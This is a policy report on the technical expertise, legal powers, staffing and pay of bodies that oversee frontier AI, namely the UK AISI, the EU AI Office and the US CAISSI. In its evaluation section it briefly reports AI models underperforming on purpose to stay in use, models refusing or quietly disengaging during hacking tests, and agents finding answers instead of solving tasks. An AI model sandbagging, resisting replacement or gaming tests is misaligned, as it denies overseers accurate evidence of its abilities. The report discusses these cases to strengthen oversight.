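# Technical competence inside the bodies that oversee frontier AI

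## What must an oversight body know and be able to do?

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) quotes a common definition of frontier AI models as those that can do a wide variety of tasks at least as well as today's most advanced ones. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models, and since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies to check those companies' work. But most of the people who understand the models work for the companies. An oversight body must therefore find enough technical knowledge of its own to judge what the companies tell it, and keep that knowledge as the technology changes.

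Such a body's main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) breaks an evaluation into parts, including the capability being measured, the purpose of measuring it, and a task that turns the capability into a concrete problem. Many frontier models now operate as agents, which plan, use software tools and work through many steps. For an agent, the task may be a whole project, such as breaking into a practice computer network.

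### The bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests models, often before their release, and publishes research on how to test them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its testing. However, companies give AISI access voluntarily, and only new legislation could require them to do so.

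Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. It is part of the Commerce Department and also depends on voluntary cooperation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars itself, publishes the data and sets national standards.

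The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compared its functions with AISI's and found much overlap in testing and in watching for new risks, but only the AI Office applies rules and investigates suspected breaches. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists them by article of the EU's AI Act: the Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The fines run up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A Commission spokesman told journalists that the Commission can recall a model in extreme cases, as reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern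 mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Legislatures oversee frontier AI indirectly, by writing laws, approving funding, and questioning ministers and companies. Until 1995, the US Congress had its own technical staff for such subjects in the Office of Technology Assessment. In the UK, eleven MPs on the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee drew on witnesses and written evidence for *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety.

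### What the company knows

The companies know much more about their models than any of these bodies do, a gap known as information asymmetry. An overseer starts with the company's report, while the company also knows how it trained the model, which tests it ran and under what settings, and which results it left out.

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, as 高 recounts. The AI Office now has the legal power to require such information, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. To write a good request, its staff need to know what a company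 could have measured but did not.

### Four levels of competence

Technical competence in an overseer comes in degrees, and it helps to separate four:

1. Reading: staff can follow a company's report and check that its conclusions follow from its figures.
2. Questioning: staff notice what the report omits and ask for it.
3. Repeating: staff run the company's tests themselves and compare the results.
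4. Designing: staff build new tests for dangers that the company's tests miss or can no longer measure.

Suppose a company reports that its new model solved five of 100 hacking tasks and concludes that the model would be of little use to an attacker. The overseer has to decide whether the model lacks the skill or the company gave it too few attempts, weak tools or poor prompts.

A competent reader can confirm that a score of five in a hundred falls below whatever danger threshold the company has set. That check is worth doing, but it can't establish whether the model is incapable or the company tested it half-heartedly, because either could produce the same score.

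Staff who can question test results would probably first ask how many attempts the tester made. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten will still fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so a tester who stops after ten can easily record a task as impossible when a patient attacker would finish it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 5%, the chance is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty.

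They would then ask how much work the model could do in each attempt. Testers measure this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and usually cap the number to save money. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI produced with the security firm Irregular in March 2026, gives an illustration very close to the example here: a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million. The paper calls for every published result to state its limits on tokens, turns (the steps an agent may take), cost and time, and notes that only some organisations do so.

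A model works inside a scaffold, the surrounding software that gives it instructions, memory and access to other programs, and a better scaffold can change a test's result. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders have reportedly used scaffolding to bring out greater hacking ability in some models than tests before release had measured. Testers' efforts should be compared with what a real attacker would try. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' written safety policies, gave one company 75% on this point. The company had promised to fine-tune its model (train it further for the task), optimise its prompts, connect it to useful tools and try several agents together. The assessors still wanted to know what resources the company assumed attackers would have, and how much computing power went into the fine-tuning.

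The company answers such questions, and the overseer can check the answers only by repeating the tests. It would first run the tasks at the company's settings to see whether the five successes reappear, then raise the token limit step by step. AISI has done this with its own tasks, and models solved about 8% of them only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a practice network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into; no model got through it on fewer than 30 million tokens. The researchers also estimated the length of hacking task, in human working time, at which the best models succeed 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

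The way a model's score changes with its token budget helps show whether the model lacks the ability or just ran out of tokens. If the model in the example still solves only five tasks after a 25-fold increase in budget, it is fair to infer that it can't do the others. If its score is still climbing when the tokens run out, five is only a lower bound. On HealthBench, a test of medical questions, every model that AISI tried levelled off within its usual budget. The evidence for steep gains comes mostly from fields where an agent can check its own work, such as hacking, software and mathematics, and AISI and Irregular warn that their samples are too small to establish exact success rates.

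A flat curve can also mislead if something other than ability holds the model back, and the score alone won't show this. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that testers must also read the step-by-step record of each run. In many agent tests, tool-use errors account for at least half of the failures. AISI once underestimated models on a hacking evaluation because they refused to continue, either openly or by quietly disengaging. The same paper cites cases in which OpenAI's o3 model underperformed on purpose to stay in use. Scores can also be too high when an agent finds the answers instead of solving the problem, which again can't be seen from the score alone.

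Repeating the company's tests is no use once models pass nearly all of them. The longest task in AISI's suite of narrow hacking problems would take a person 12 hours. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on the suite's longest tasks nearly every time, even with only 2.5 million tokens, so the suite could no longer measure the limits of their ability. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the practice networks AISI built for harder measurements: a corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack and an industrial control system that takes seven. Performance across seven models kept rising with computing power, and AISI observed no plateau. For the company in the example, the counterpart would be a test it had never seen and so could not have prepared for.

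### Expertise, access, computing power and authority

An overseer with skill at all four levels would still need access to the model, the computing power to run it, and legal authority. Governments can supply any of these without the rest.

AISI lost access to unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic for 17 days in the autumn of 2026. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until a US review. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) attributes the request to worries about security. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The administration then reversed itself (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).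 AISI's staff were as skilled during the gap as before it, but they could not test those models.

The harm from a shortage of computing power is harder to notice, because the overseer still gets a score and may not know that it is too low. Testing ordinary tasks is fairly cheap. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so running a hundred tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000. Harder tasks cost more, and AISI estimates that an agent needs billions of tokens to do work that would take a person a week.

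Legal authority covers the power to gain access and the power to act on the findings. AISI has neither. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's. In the worked example, AISI could establish that the model solves 30 tasks where the company reported five, and the company could still release it. The EU AI Office, by contrast, has wide powers, but *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit is small.

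Whether Britain should give AISI authority as well as expertise is in dispute. In October 2026 the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Yet in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that Britain could lose access to technology from overseas if it legislates alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). This is a serious worry for a country that hosts few of the developers, but the 17 days in autumn weaken his argument somewhat, because Britain lost access then while relying only on goodwill.

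The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues against making AISI a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. Companies may well speak more freely to people who cannot fine them. But AISI would then have to hand its findings to a separate regulator, which would need staff who could at least read and question them.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that detailed technology rules require, so they rely on industry experts and the industry ends up shaping the rules. Dickinson would leave most of the work to courts and general law. The argument is strong against rules that fix technical details in advance. The AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing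 operations, and Caputo warned in early 2025 that such thresholds fit badly once companies gain capability from computing power used after training. The argument is weaker against the worked example, because whether a given model can break into a given network is a question of fact that an outsider with the right staff and equipment can answer without predicting how the technology will develop.

### Where the expertise can come from

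An overseer can build in-house expertise by hiring specialists. It can also borrow them through secondments, temporary postings in which people keep their job with another employer or the right to return to it. Someone seconded from an AI company knows what company reports tend to leave out, but also brings some risk of regulatory capture, in which the overseer comes to share the industry's outlook.

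An overseer can also rely on people employed elsewhere. Under delegation, a company's own employees carry out some of the official checks. CAISSI has a looser arrangement with the company Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Scale published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. This arrangement gives the overseer outside help with designing tests, the hardest of the four levels. Lastly, an overseer can convene an advisory panel of part-time experts whose advice it need not follow. A panel that meets a few times a year can read reports and ask good questions, but it cannot rerun a hundred hacking tasks at five different budgets.

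The need for security clearance, the official permission to see classified information that follows background checks, narrows all these routes. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside party with the expertise to catch mistakes. Even the voluntary framework for testing, which the White House finalised in August, was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Specialists without clearance, whoever employs them, cannot read the classified tasks, so they cannot tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it had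 too few tokens. The Federation proposes borrowing assessors from federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from the developers.

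## Can governments hire and keep frontier AI specialists?

An overseer that wants in-house expertise has to recruit from the same small pool of people as the companies it oversees. AISI pays its specialists at most £145,000 a year, apart from its senior leaders. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that leading AI companies pay senior technical staff in their European offices a base salary of $241,000 to $422,000 (roughly £180,000 to £314,000) and often add shares in the company. AISI has still recruited more than a hundred specialists. The EU AI Office, which has far more legal power than AISI, has found hiring much harder.

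### Staff and budgets

AISI employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them in technical roles, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) reports over 100 technical staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, lists roughly 100 employees in total, but that figure matches only the technical staff.

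Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, told the European Parliament in 2026 that the EU AI Office has more than 140 staff. Many of them do not work on frontier models. The Commission lists six units in the Office, including one for robotics and one for health. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen put the AI safety unit at over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan counted 36 people in the unit in July 2026, just before the Office gained its enforcement powers. The two counts may have been taken at different times or include different posts.

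Is 40 enough? Gardhouse and colleagues point out that METR, a private organisation that evaluates frontier models, employs 30 people to study little more than the risks of AI agents, while the AI Office has to cover every systemic risk named in the AI Act's code of practice. The experts who led the code's drafting wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. In September 2026, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reported that eight think tanks had asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030. These targets differ partly because they refer to different teams, but each is at least double, if not several times, the size of the existing team.

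The American centre has much less money than AISI. The Star puts its 2026 funding at about $10 million. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary and benefits, $10 million would pay for 40 specialists and leave nothing for computing power.

| | AISI | EU AI Office | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | About 250 (August 2025, Transformer) | More than 140 (2026, Agence Europe) | No firm figure |
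| Technical staff | Over 100 (July 2026, Department for Science, Innovation and Technology) | Most of a safety unit of 36 to just over 40 (2026) | No firm figure |
| Budget | £360 million in government backing, apparently over several years (May 2026, The Star) | €46.5 million (reported September 2025, Transformer) | About $10 million for 2026 (The Star) |
| Technical pay | £65,000 to £145,000 (August 2026) | About $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed (September 2025, Transformer) | Up to about $197,000 on the general federal scale (2026) |
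| Nationality | Almost any, for technical posts (November 2026) | EU citizens only (July 2026) | Normally US citizens (2026) |
| Time to hire | No firm figure | Several months (September 2025, Transformer) | About 100 days on average across the federal government (2023) |

### How AISI hires

British government departments must normally fill posts by fair and open competition, which means advertising the job and appointing the best candidate on merit. An independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, enforces the rule. In 2024 AISI told the Commission that this process did not suit the people it wanted, who were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the arrangement that followed.

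AISI's exemption from open competition rests on section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, which lets the Civil Service Commission exempt an appointment only if the needs of the civil service justify it or if the exemption enables someone to join a government employment scheme. AISI's parent department argued that the team had to start quickly on an urgent goal and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills.

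The Commission then tried "class approvals", which cover a type of post in advance so that AISI can appoint anyone who meets the agreed conditions. The conditions specify the kind of role and how AISI must assess candidates, including both technical and behavioural interviews. At first the approvals covered only a few people. AISI reported regularly on how it used the approvals, and the Commission raised the department's allowance of exceptions as its confidence grew. The Commission has since extended the method to other organisations. It publishes every exception it approves at Pay Band 2 (a senior civil service grade) and above.

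Open competition exists to stop ministers and managers from giving jobs to their friends, which an institute that recruits from a small professional circle could easily do without meaning to. The interviews and reporting reduce that risk. But the Commission has an interest in presenting its own pilot as a success, and its account omits how many people AISI hired and how long it took to hire them.

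Applicants to the AI Security Institute (AISI) send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests such as a coding exercise, and then sit two to four interviews, according to the institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. They then undergo background checks, and some posts also require vetting. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, but its non-technical staff must meet the civil service's ordinary nationality rules.

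AISI pays its specialists a civil service salary with a technical allowance on top. In 2025 the top salary of £145,000 consisted of £68,770 in base pay and £76,230 in allowance. The employee can spend both parts freely, but AISI pays its pension contribution of 28.97% on the base alone:

- Contribution on the base: 0.2897 × £68,770 = £19,923
- Contribution if the whole salary counted: 0.2897 × £145,000 = £42,007

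The specialist therefore receives about £22,000 a year less in pension contributions than an official whose £145,000 was all base pay.

By August 2026 the split between base salary and allowance had changed. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* gives a top base of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395, which still add up to £145,000. The base had risen by £5,835 (8.5%), and AISI had cut the allowance by the same amount. Someone at the top level gained £1,690 in pension contributions but no cash, so inflation reduced the value of their pay. The two highest levels share the same base, so promotion from one to the other raises only the allowance.

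The allowance makes the most difference in jobs where the government competes with the companies for staff. AISI's policy staff don't receive it. Gardhouse and colleagues put the base pay of these staff at $49,000 to $74,000, compared with $52,000 to $109,000 for policy and legal officers at the Commission. Britain's pay advantage over the Commission is therefore limited to technical posts.

### Why Brussels is slower

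The AI Office hires under the same rules as the rest of the European Commission. It recruits many of its specialists as contract agents, who are temporary staff in fixed grades. It sets each recruit's grade and step based on previous experience, and it has no equivalent of AISI's allowance to raise an offer.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) shows how the process works. The Commission expected to recruit about 40 contract agents during 2027 and asked interested people to apply by 8 September 2026. Applicants had to:

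1. be EU citizens, with thorough knowledge of one official EU language and satisfactory knowledge of a second;
2. register in the database of the EU's central recruitment office, as well as sending the AI Office a separate form;
3. wait for a suitable vacancy, at which point the AI Office searches the forms for the best matches;
4. pass the recruitment office's computer-based multiple-choice test, if they had not already done so;
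5. attend an interview, which still guaranteed no job.

A successful candidate who applied on the last day might start work four to sixteen months later. The 40 posts depended on the 2027 budget, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment. The call covers lawyers, operations staff and paralegals as well as engineers, and divides the posts mainly between the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance.

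The first contract lasts one year. The Commission can renew it up to a total of six years, so somebody who joins in January 2027 will normally have to leave that kind of post by January 2033. Large AI companies don't impose such a limit, and a specialist with an offer from one of them is unlikely to wait a year for a one-year contract. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while their applications were being processed.

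National balance is a less certain obstacle. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a vacancy notice for a legal officer, encourages applicants from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, but states that the Commission selects on merit and reserves no posts by nationality. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thinks an unwritten political wish for balance is more likely than a fixed requirement. Such a wish could still slow a hiring decision when a small team lacks several nationalities.

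The citizenship rule probably excludes more people. It rules out British, American, Indian, Chinese and other non-EU researchers, including many who already live in Europe. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that few AI specialists are EU nationals, and that those in demand often move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

The senior posts took longest to fill. The AI safety unit had no head from the Office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an official with two decades in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The Office still had no lead scientific adviser then, although applications had closed a year earlier. In 2024, Petropoulos and Reddel had warned against choosing the adviser from inside the Commission,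 in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. They argued that good scientists would not join an office without a well-qualified scientist at its head, which would make this vacancy more damaging than an ordinary one.

That argument seems right, though the Office did attract some strong researchers while the posts were empty. Jan Brauner came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. Two hiring rounds in 2024 brought in 27 technology specialists. The Office can recruit good people one at a time, but it is unclear whether it can do so fast enough for its new duties. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported in October that the Commission was still facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

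### Pay at AISI, in Brussels and in industry

Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for senior technical work, converted into US dollars:

| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| AISI | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, with some posts above $724,000 |

The lowest pay in the companies' range is more than twice the highest at the AI Office and about 1.4 times the highest at AISI. METR is a useful comparison because it does much the same work as a government tester. Its lowest figure is higher than AISI's highest, so a specialist who wants to evaluate dangerous models can earn considerably more than at AISI without joining a company that builds them.

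These figures are approximate. The government salaries come from official pay scales and job adverts, while the company figures come from Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay. The comparison also leaves out tax and allowances. AI Office staff pay an EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, and some receive expatriation and family allowances, so the difference in take-home pay between Brussels and London is smaller than the table suggests. Company shares, however, make the gap between government and company pay larger than the table suggests. Transformer reports that technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages, and in a few cases hundreds of millions of dollars.

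No government will match that. The Commission could more realistically aim to match AISI, and Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the AI Office mainly for falling short of other public bodies. Britain has shown that a government can pay specialists well above its normal rates without changing the pay scale for everyone else.

### American hiring powers

US law gives agencies several ways to hire specialists faster or pay them more. Under direct-hire authority, an agency with a severe shortage of candidates can appoint a qualified applicant without ranking the others. Schedule A allows it to fill certain posts without the usual competitive hiring process. Critical position pay lifts the normal salary ceiling for a limited number of jobs that need exceptional expertise. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department laboratory that housed CAISSI's two predecessors,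 has also used broad pay bands since the late 1980s. These give managers more choice over a recruit's starting salary, though the general ceiling of about $197,000 still applies to most staff.

Financial regulators have more freedom to set pay. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989, which let the federal bank regulators set salaries outside the general federal pay scale. The Securities and Exchange Commission gained similar freedom in 2002. The law directs these regulators to keep their pay comparable with one another's, which limits how far they can outbid each other for examiners. Bank regulators also raise most of their money from the institutions they supervise, so they can offer higher salaries without waiting for Congress to approve the funds each year.

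This is a close precedent for AI, since Congress accepted that people who supervise a highly paid industry need more than a standard government salary. Extending it to CAISI would take legislation, and permission to pay more would be of little use to the centre with a budget of $10 million a year. A levy on AI companies could supply the money, but it would make the centre's income depend on the industry it tests.

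The Biden administration tried to recruit AI specialists across the government. Its October 2023 executive order on AI called for a rapid increase in hiring, and in December the federal personnel office approved direct hiring for several types of AI job. By July 2024 the White House counted more than 200 recruits. The government could therefore hire quickly, but most recruits went to agencies that use AI in their own work, so the total doesn't show whether it could staff an overseer of frontier models.

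The change of government in 2025 undid part of this. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day in office, and in February agencies began dismissing thousands of probationary employees. Federal staff usually spend their first year or two on probation, with little protection against dismissal, so the cuts fell hardest on recent recruits. In March the administration closed 18F, a team of technologists that built software for other agencies. Governments have traditionally offered job security to make up for low salaries. After 2025 specialists had good reason to doubt that security, and no hiring authority can do much to restore it.

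### Keeping the specialists

An overseer that hires well can still lose its knowledge if people leave quickly. If it has 100 specialists who stay four years on average, it needs to hire 25 a year to keep its numbers steady, or 50 a year if they stay only two. AISI's growth from about 90 technical staff to over 100 doesn't show how many people left in the meantime.

The way it recruits may shorten these stays. The Civil Service Commission describes exceptions to open competition as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period, and some staff told The Star that they saw the job as a "tour of duty". Short stays have some value in such a fast-moving field, because newcomers bring recent knowledge of how companies build models. But newcomers don't know why a test from two years ago gave a misleading result, or which questions a company avoided last time.

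AISI's leadership changed almost completely in 2026. In May its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly a senior AI official at the intelligence agency GCHQ. By 7 September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) had addressed Henry de Zoete as director in a letter complaining that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting. De Zoete shared the leadership with Nate Burnikell by the end of November, when they wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

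The technical leaders changed too. At the end of September, Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI and helped to set up AISI, gave up her full-time posts as its chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes this to personal circumstances. She became vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, so AISI can still draw on her knowledge, but not every day. By November, AISI's careers page still used praise of the institute from Geoffrey Irving, who had come from Google DeepMind, and the Oxford professor Yarin Gal, but described them as its former chief scientist and former research director.

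None of this shows that low pay drove anyone away. Leung gave a different reason, and researchers such as Gal often spend a few years in government between other posts. But their departures mean that AISI's continuity now depends more on the people who worked below them, including team leaders who could earn much more elsewhere.

These changes overlapped with a reorganisation in July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved AISI into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. In Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, the peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that such reorganisations take 12 months, in which companies produce three generations of frontier models. The move brings AISI closer to the prime minister, which should help it to get attention and perhaps to recruit, but it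 also separates AISI from the department that obtained its hiring exceptions. The salary table in AISI's job adverts was the same in August as in June, so the move had not affected pay by then.

The work itself can be hard to bear. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* (이원지, 2026), a Korean summary of a Financial Times report from 22 September, says several AISI employees had taken leave because of mental strain. People who study the dangers of AI directly described anxiety and exhaustion. "Several" could be a small share of a staff of about 250, and it is hard to say whether the problem is unusual without a comparison with other demanding research jobs. But every absence matters when only a handful of people know how to test for a particular danger.

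### Can mission, access and publishing make up for lower pay?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can't compete on salary, so it advertises influence on government, access to models before their release, and the chance to publish. Its supporters can cite its recruits as evidence that this works. Its job advert *Software Engineer* mentions colleagues from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. The Star reports that many staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard. Ian Hogarth, the chair, sold his shares in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the time, and by May 2026 it was heading for $900 billion.

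These cases show that a sense of purpose matters a great deal to some people, but not how many it persuades, because articles about AISI don't cover the specialists who saw the salary and went elsewhere. Britain also nearly doubled the base salary at the top level, sped up hiring and opened its technical posts to foreigners, so it did not rely on purpose alone.

The EU AI Office has recruited less easily than AISI, although it also has a public mission and, unlike AISI, can fine companies. This suggests that a public mission isn't enough to attract specialists, but the two bodies also differ in pay, hiring speed, nationality rules and city, so their records don't show how much each factor matters. At least two AI Office employees moved to AISI in 2025, and Grosse-Holz had earlier moved from AISI to the AI Office, but these are too few moves to support a conclusion.

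Access to models does less to attract specialists to AISI than it might seem. AISI offers more than a university, where few researchers can test an unreleased model with ample computing power. But employees of the company that built the model have more still, including knowledge of its training that AISI's researchers do not receive. AISI's access is also insecure. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. In September AISI did not get early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, and the 17-day interruption described earlier came in the same season. Researchers who gave up large salaries to work on the newest models would have reason to be disappointed.

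AISI also limits what its researchers can publish. Its adverts promise research without pressure to build products, but the institute shares much of its work only with certain government agencies and companies, because a detailed account of how to make a model explain a bioweapon would help an attacker. The most sensitive projects may therefore appeal less to researchers who hope to return to a university, where careers depend on published papers.

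The mission is the attraction that companies find hardest to copy, although some also employ large safety teams and tell recruits that the work serves the public. It seems to work best for a limited time. At the exchange rate The Star used, AISI's top salary is about $195,000, so a specialist who could earn between $241,000 and $422,000 at a company gives up $92,000 to $454,000 over two years, not counting shares. Somebody with savings and no children might accept lower pay for two years but not for ten. Even Hogarth, who had made his money as an investor, mentioned his mortgage when he described selling his shares.

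## What do secondments and job moves bring, and what do they cost?

Some specialists who would turn down a permanent government job will come on secondment. Others come on fellowships, in which an outside organisation pays a specialist to work in a public body, usually with no job guaranteed afterwards.

### How the postings work

| Scheme | Who takes part | Who pays | Usual length | Afterwards |
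|---|---|---|---|---|
| British civil service secondment | Staff of companies, universities, charities and other public bodies | Home employer, which the department often refunds | Up to two years | Return to home employer |
| EU seconded national expert | Mostly civil servants of member states | Home employer pays the salary, the Commission a living allowance | Six months to two years, renewable to four | Return to home employer |
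| US Intergovernmental Personnel Act posting | Staff of universities, state and local governments, research centres and some non-profits | The agency and the home employer agree a split | Up to two years, extendable to four | Return to home employer |
| AAAS congressional fellowship | Scientists and engineers, mostly with doctorates | Scientific societies and other donors | One year | No guaranteed job |
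| TechCongress fellowship | Technologists | Mostly foundations | About a year | No guaranteed job |
| Horizon fellowship | Specialists in AI, biotechnology and similar fields | Philanthropic funders, sometimes with the host | Up to two years | No guaranteed job |

In Britain, a secondment needs only an agreement between the department, the home employer and the specialist. The civil service's recruitment rules let departments bring in secondees for up to two years without open competition, so an overseer can fill a gap quickly.

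The European Commission's seconded national experts come mainly from national ministries and regulators, though the Commission can make exceptions for people from universities and non-profit research organisations. They assist the Commission's own officials and don't normally manage them.

The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 also excludes for-profit companies. Federal agencies can use it to borrow a professor or a researcher from a federally funded laboratory, and the National Science Foundation has long staffed many of its grant programmes this way. But an engineer at OpenAI or Google would have to resign before joining CAISI or the EU AI Office, unless the government used some other scheme. AISI could take the same engineer on secondment.

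Congress relies more on fellowships. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run its congressional programme since 1973. TechCongress placed its first technologists in 2016, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service started in 2022 with a focus on emerging technology. A congressional office gets a specialist without using its own small staff budget, but the funder who pays the fellow has its own interests.

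### What a posting brings and what it costs

Secondees from AI companies know how their colleagues test models today, so they can tell an overseer that a token limit is unusually low or that a company could easily have tried a better scaffold. This knowledge goes out of date quickly. Lionel Tarassenko described a pace of three model generations a year. At that pace, a secondee who stays for two years misses six generations.

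Very short postings also lose a larger share of their time to learning how the office works. If that takes a newcomer three months, it uses up a quarter of a one-year fellowship but only an eighth of a two-year secondment. When the fellow or secondee leaves, the office loses their technical knowledge and what they learned about the office, unless a permanent employee has worked alongside them. Overseers can reduce the loss by overlapping postings by a month or two, and by making sure the next person can find test code and records of past disputes with companies.

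Divided loyalty is harder to manage. A secondee who will return to a company has reason not to embarrass it, even if nobody there has asked for a favour. With EU national experts, the concern is more about the home government, which may want lenient treatment for a company based there.

Secondees also learn secrets. Someone on loan from an AI company to a government tester could see the weaknesses of a competitor's unreleased model and then return to work on a rival product. US law makes it a crime for federal staff, including people on Intergovernmental Personnel Act postings, to disclose trade secrets without authority. But secondees can't forget what they have learned, so a competitor may share less with the tester, which would then have gained a specialist but lost some of its access to models.

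### Regulatory capture

Many of these concerns reflect a fear of regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, and Dickinson quotes his view that regulation is "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler argued that companies want regulation because it can protect them from competitors.

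The prospect of a job can lead to regulatory capture without anyone making a deal. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower might expose, while a regulator can learn what earns a good job by watching whom companies hire.

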